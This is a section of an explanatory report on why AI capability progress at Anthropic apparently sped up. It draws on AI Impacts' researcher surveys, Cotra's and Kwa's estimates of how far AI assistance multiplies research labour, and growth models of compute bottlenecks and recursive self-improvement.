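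Evidence from one company can show that its models are improving faster, and internal records can rule out some explanations, as METR did with compute. Such evidence is much less useful for estimating how much each cause contributed when several grew together. After October 2025, Anthropic had better coding agents, more researchers, a larger model and at least one factor that it won't name. With only one company and one change in the rate of improvement to study, almost any split among these causes will fit the scores.

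Anthropic could get better evidence from an experiment in which randomly chosen research teams use an older version of Claude for a few months, comparing how much they and the other teams improve the models. This would lose some research time, and Anthropic has little commercial reason to do it. Without such an experiment, the next year of scores will help. If Anthropic was catching up, or had a late benefit from reasoning training, its pace should slow towards that of its rivals. If AI assistance is the main cause, its pace should keep rising as the assistants improve, and so should OpenAI's.

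## Surveys of researchers and economic growth models

The effect on AI progress of having half as many chips or researchers over the past decade has to be estimated, because nobody can rerun the decade to measure it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked researchers to imagine how much slower AI would have improved. Economists try to calculate this with growth models, which are equations for how staff, computers and other inputs produce discoveries.

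### What AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) went to about 4,271 people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) replied. For each question about causes, respondents imagined a past with less of one input and answered, "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?" The table gives the median answers.

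| Input | What respondents had to imagine | Progress lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper hardware | Costs fell 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Training datasets | Half as much work on their size and availability | 50% |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Funding | Half as much money | 35% |
| Researchers | Half as much effort, such as 500 people instead of 1,000 | 25% |

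The answers add up to 220% and aren't shares of a total, because the inputs overlap. A laboratory with less money would also have hired fewer people and bought fewer chips.

AI Impacts repeated the questions with a much larger sample in October 2023. It wrote to 18,459 working addresses of people who had published at six venues, offered them $50 each, and got 2,778 replies (15%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents again thought a smaller fall in hardware costs would have slowed AI progress the most. They thought halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. Algorithmic progress had tied for second place a year earlier, so only the top and bottom of the ranking look stable.

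The ranking is less informative than it seems because the questions describe cuts of different sizes. Computing is four times as expensive as it actually became in the hardware question, while funding is only halved in the funding question. The cut in the algorithms question is far larger. If algorithmic efficiency grew 3x a year, a low estimate, it grew about 59,000-fold in a decade, and half as much progress on a logarithmic scale would leave it 243 times lower. Hardware may rank above funding partly because its cut was larger, but it also ranked above algorithms, even though its cut was much smaller than theirs.

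The 60% figure for hardware is also too high for ordinary growth accounting. If each input adds its own contribution to progress on a logarithmic scale, halving the growth of one input can't reduce total progress by more than half. Respondents may have thought that expensive computing would have held back the other inputs too, for example by delaying the discovery of methods that need large experiments. That would fit the hardware explanation well. But they may also have misunderstood the question. Grace and colleagues suspect that some did, because so many answered exactly 0% or 100%.

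The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* argued that the fairly even answers count against the common view that cheaper computing is the main driver of progress. The 2025 journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the same results without that argument.

### Opinions from before the speed-up

The second survey closed on 24 October 2023, about six months before the ECI began rising faster and almost eleven months before o1-preview, so its results can't be used to identify what caused the acceleration. They show what researchers thought had driven the previous decade of progress, before the success of reasoning models could influence their views. The five inputs did not include robotics or AI's help with research.

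Respondents also said whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or second half of their time in it. In 2023, 60% chose the second half and 17% the first. The median respondent had worked in the area for five years. Majorities had also chosen the second half in 2016 (67%) and 2022 (56%). Either many areas of AI have kept speeding up, or people remember recent advances better. Researchers' sense that the field is accelerating is therefore weak evidence that it sped up at any particular date.

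The sample also probably underrepresents the people who knew most about large training runs. Grace and colleagues found that industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among people who hadn't replied.

The survey did ask about future feedback. It described an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. Of 299 respondents, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be right, 24% gave it about even odds and 47% thought it unlikely, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The median answer had been the same in 2016 and 2022. A growth model can't settle whether the argument is right, but it can show what that depends on.

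### How a growth model describes research

A production function is an equation for the output that a given set of inputs yields. The simplest one for AI research is:

research output = labour^*a* × experiment compute^(1 − *a*)

Labour includes the work of both people and AI systems, and experiment compute is the compute that researchers use to test ideas. Each quantity is a multiple of its starting value. Economists call this type of equation a Cobb-Douglas function. If *a* is 0.5, the two inputs have equal weight, and multiplying labour by ten while compute stays the same multiplies output by √10, or about 3.2. The next tenfold increase has the same proportional effect, so each extra researcher adds less than the one before.

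Returns to research also diminish because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the same effort later produces less progress. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Several prominent researchers have said that such agents so far find only the easy improvements. If so, a new agent produces some quick gains, but people still have to find the improvements it can't.

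The model also has to specify how well one input can replace the other. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as with two brands of petrol. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, as with buses and drivers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A more general production function with equal weights is:

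research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

As σ approaches 1, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas equation. As σ approaches 0, output is limited by whichever input is scarcer. The table shows what happens when labour grows and experiment compute doesn't.

| σ | Output from 10x the labour | Labour needed for 2x output | Labour needed for 3x output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
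| Infinite | 5.5x | 3x | 5x |
| 2 | 4.3x | 3.3x | 6.1x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 4x | 9x |
| 0.8 | 2.7x | 4.6x | 14x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| 0 | 1x | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

Small changes in σ near 1 make only a moderate difference. Once σ falls to 0.5, even unlimited labour can't quite double research output.

### Cotra's calculation

The day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, METR staff member Cotra (2026) worked backwards from the result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asking how much AI must be adding to researchers' work if it has doubled the pace of capability progress. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence.

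Cotra starts from the idea that capability depends on effective compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, all of the extra progress has to come from efficiency. Let *s* be the share of ordinary progress that comes from efficiency. To double the rate of progress, efficiency must improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast as before, which is 3 times as fast if *s* is a half and 2.5 times if it is two-thirds. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 times because the speed-up may be smaller than METR's estimate and AI may not have caused all of it.

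Next, she assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute matter about equally. Output then grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by the square of the required speed-up, which is 4x to 9x.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute was enough to offset the rising difficulty. At the faster pace, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, while hiring continues at about its old rate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is 10x, though it could plausibly be much higher or lower.

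An example with made-up numbers shows how much depends on this step. Suppose efficiency must improve 2.5 times as fast, which takes 6.25 times the labour at first. Suppose also that, at the old pace, research output had to grow 1.5 times a year to keep up with rising difficulty. At the new pace it has to grow about 2.8 times a year, and AI has to supply the extra. The labour needed rises to about 11 times after six months and 21 times after a year. The figure after a year would be 11 times if output had to grow only 1.2 times a year at the old pace, and 50 times if it had to double every year.

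Cotra's 10x means that it is as if each researcher lived through ten days of work in every calendar day. This differs from giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way and have to coordinate. She notes that her figure is close to the 12x from Anthropic's informal staff polls, but those polls are weak confirmation.

The calculation also can't be used as evidence that AI caused the acceleration, because it is based on METR's conclusion that AI did and only derives what else would have to be true. If the public scores include a one-off jump from a larger model, the required increase in labour is smaller.

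### If compute is a strict bottleneck

If σ is close to 0, Cotra's second step fails. Researchers with ten times as many ideas but the same number of chips could not test most of them, and no amount of AI labour could double the pace. Doubling it would require experiment compute to grow faster or AI to get more information out of each experiment.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, with two models. Compute and labour are strong substitutes in the baseline model, but strong complements, with σ around 0, in an alternative that allows for the growing size of frontier experiments.

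The difference comes from what counts as a fixed amount of experiment compute. Suppose a company has ten times as many chips as before, but its latest model also takes ten times as much compute to train. It can run ten times as many experiments of the old size, but no more full-size ones than before. The company's compute for research has therefore grown tenfold if small experiments are good enough, but hasn't grown at all if researchers have to test ideas at full size.

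Experiments give some support to both models. Small tests understate the advantage of methods such as the transformer, which grows with scale, but some important advances, such as the reinforcement learning used in DeepSeek-R1, take little compute to test.

Whitfill and Wu warn that they had limited data, especially on wages and research compute. Economists usually estimate σ from how companies respond when one input gets cheaper relative to the other. If chips halve in price relative to researchers and companies respond by using four times as many chips per researcher, σ is 2. If they keep the same ratio, σ is 0. AI companies rarely publish the wage and compute figures needed for this estimate, and they may buy chips for many reasons other than price.

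METR's findings are some evidence against a strict bottleneck at Anthropic. If AI supplied most of the doubling, and experiment compute grew no faster than before, σ can't be close to 0 there. With equal weights, efficiency can improve 2.5 times as fast only if σ is above about 0.57. But this argument relies on METR's reasons for crediting AI, which are redacted, and a bottleneck could still appear as labour keeps growing.

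### What Anthropic's code output implies

Cotra starts with the speed of progress and infers the gain in labour. Kwa's analysis approaches the same quantity from the other direction, starting with the eightfold increase in code per engineer at Anthropic.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In a Cobb-Douglas model, a researcher who produces eight times as much code then produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Kwa's σ measures how well code can replace other research work, such as planning and interpreting results, so it is a different quantity from the σ for labour and compute.

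Surprisingly, his answer hardly depends on σ. His equations give these results for an eightfold increase in code:

| σ between code and other work | Coding speed per hour | Time spent coding | Research output per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.7x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.8x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.9x |

If code and other work are complements, researchers move their time away from coding, so an eightfold increase in code means AI must have made coding extremely fast. If they are substitutes, researchers move into coding and a smaller speedup is enough. The two effects nearly cancel. Kwa also rules out strict complements, because code output could then at most double.

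The main weakness of the 2.8x estimate is that it may overvalue the code. In METR's 2025 trial, ten programmers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by 1.83, the middle of that range, lowers the estimate to about 2.1x. A colleague of Kwa's suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that half of it might be nearly worthless, which would lower the estimate to about 1.6x. Researchers may also spend more time coding because AI has made it more enjoyable, whereas the model assumes that they always use their time in the best way. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x.

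Kwa's result of 2.8x is much lower than Cotra's 10x, but it covers the spring of 2026, counts only help with code, and doesn't assume that AI doubled the pace. Working backward from 2.8x through the first two steps of Cotra's model gives efficiency that improves 1.7 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. That is close to dprkay's guess of about 1.5x for much of the year. By Kwa's method, the later figure of 45 times as much code would imply a gain of 6.7x, which is within Cotra's range, though a larger share of that code may be of little use.

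### When feedback sustains itself

Cotra thinks a reasonable default is that the acceleration will compound. That depends on how strongly today's progress contributes to later progress. In a note on a paper by two of its researchers and seven other economists, METR (2026) explains that it wants to know this because it tries to forecast how capable AI will become.

That paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), describes two ways better algorithms affect the search for further ones. They can directly make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they produce more capable AI that can do more of the research. An elasticity measures the combined effect as the percentage by which the yearly gain in efficiency rises when efficiency is 1% higher.

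If other inputs, such as people and chips, don't grow, percentage growth in efficiency rises over time when the elasticity is above 1 and falls when it is below 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, a doubling of efficiency makes the yearly gain only 1.4 times as large, so percentage growth falls by about 30%. With an elasticity of 1.5, the yearly gain becomes 2.8 times as large, and percentage growth rises by about 40%.

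Bottlenecks lower the elasticity. AI may be able to help with only some parts of research, and human labor would still limit progress on the rest. Experiments need compute, and so does inference for AI systems that do research. A shortage of compute for the final training run could also keep better algorithms from producing better models.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates how much human work can limit research. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, unlimited effective compute still can't raise research capacity above:

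ceiling = human labour / (1 − α)^(1 / (1 − σ))

Here σ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how well extra work on some tasks can replace work on others. If σ is 0.5, capacity can rise at most fourfold when AI can do half of the tasks and a hundredfold when it can do 90%. If σ is 0, so that work on one task can't replace work on another at all, the limits are only twofold and tenfold, because people can at best concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do. A tenfold gain in labour, like the one Cotra infers, would therefore require AI to be able to do at least 68% of the tasks if σ is 0.5 and 90% if it is 0.

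The public data from Anthropic don't show that feedback has become self-sustaining. A straight line fits the scores since October 2025 well, and the company's compute and staff grew throughout that time. A model with an elasticity below 1 would predict this pattern, in which a constant pace needs ever more inputs. But one year of scores is too little to rule out stronger feedback.

### Measured and chosen assumptions

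Both calculations combine some real measurements with assumptions that the modellers picked because they seemed reasonable or made the equations simple.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed-up at Anthropic | About 2x | Measured, on one company's models |
| Efficiency's share of ordinary progress | About half to two-thirds | Estimated indirectly |
| Weights of labour and experiment compute | Equal | Chosen |
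| σ between labour and compute | 1 | Chosen; the two estimates conflict |
| Effect of harder ideas | Raises 4–9x to about 10x | Chosen |
| Increase in code per engineer | 8x | Counted by Anthropic, without measuring the code's value |
| Earlier share of research time spent coding | Half | Chosen after Kwa asked other people |

The amount of labour needed to double overall progress depends heavily on the estimated share. With equal weights, the wider range of 32% to 72% from growth accounting implies between 6 and 17 times as much labour, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The weights matter about as much. If efficiency has to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, lowering labour's weight from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the requirement from 4–9x to 6–16x.

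Better data could replace several of these guesses. Anthropic knows how its researchers divide their time and how much compute each experiment uses, and METR has seen some of those records. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate σ. For example, a company could give some research teams more chips and others more AI assistance, then compare how quickly each group finds improvements that still work in a full-size model.
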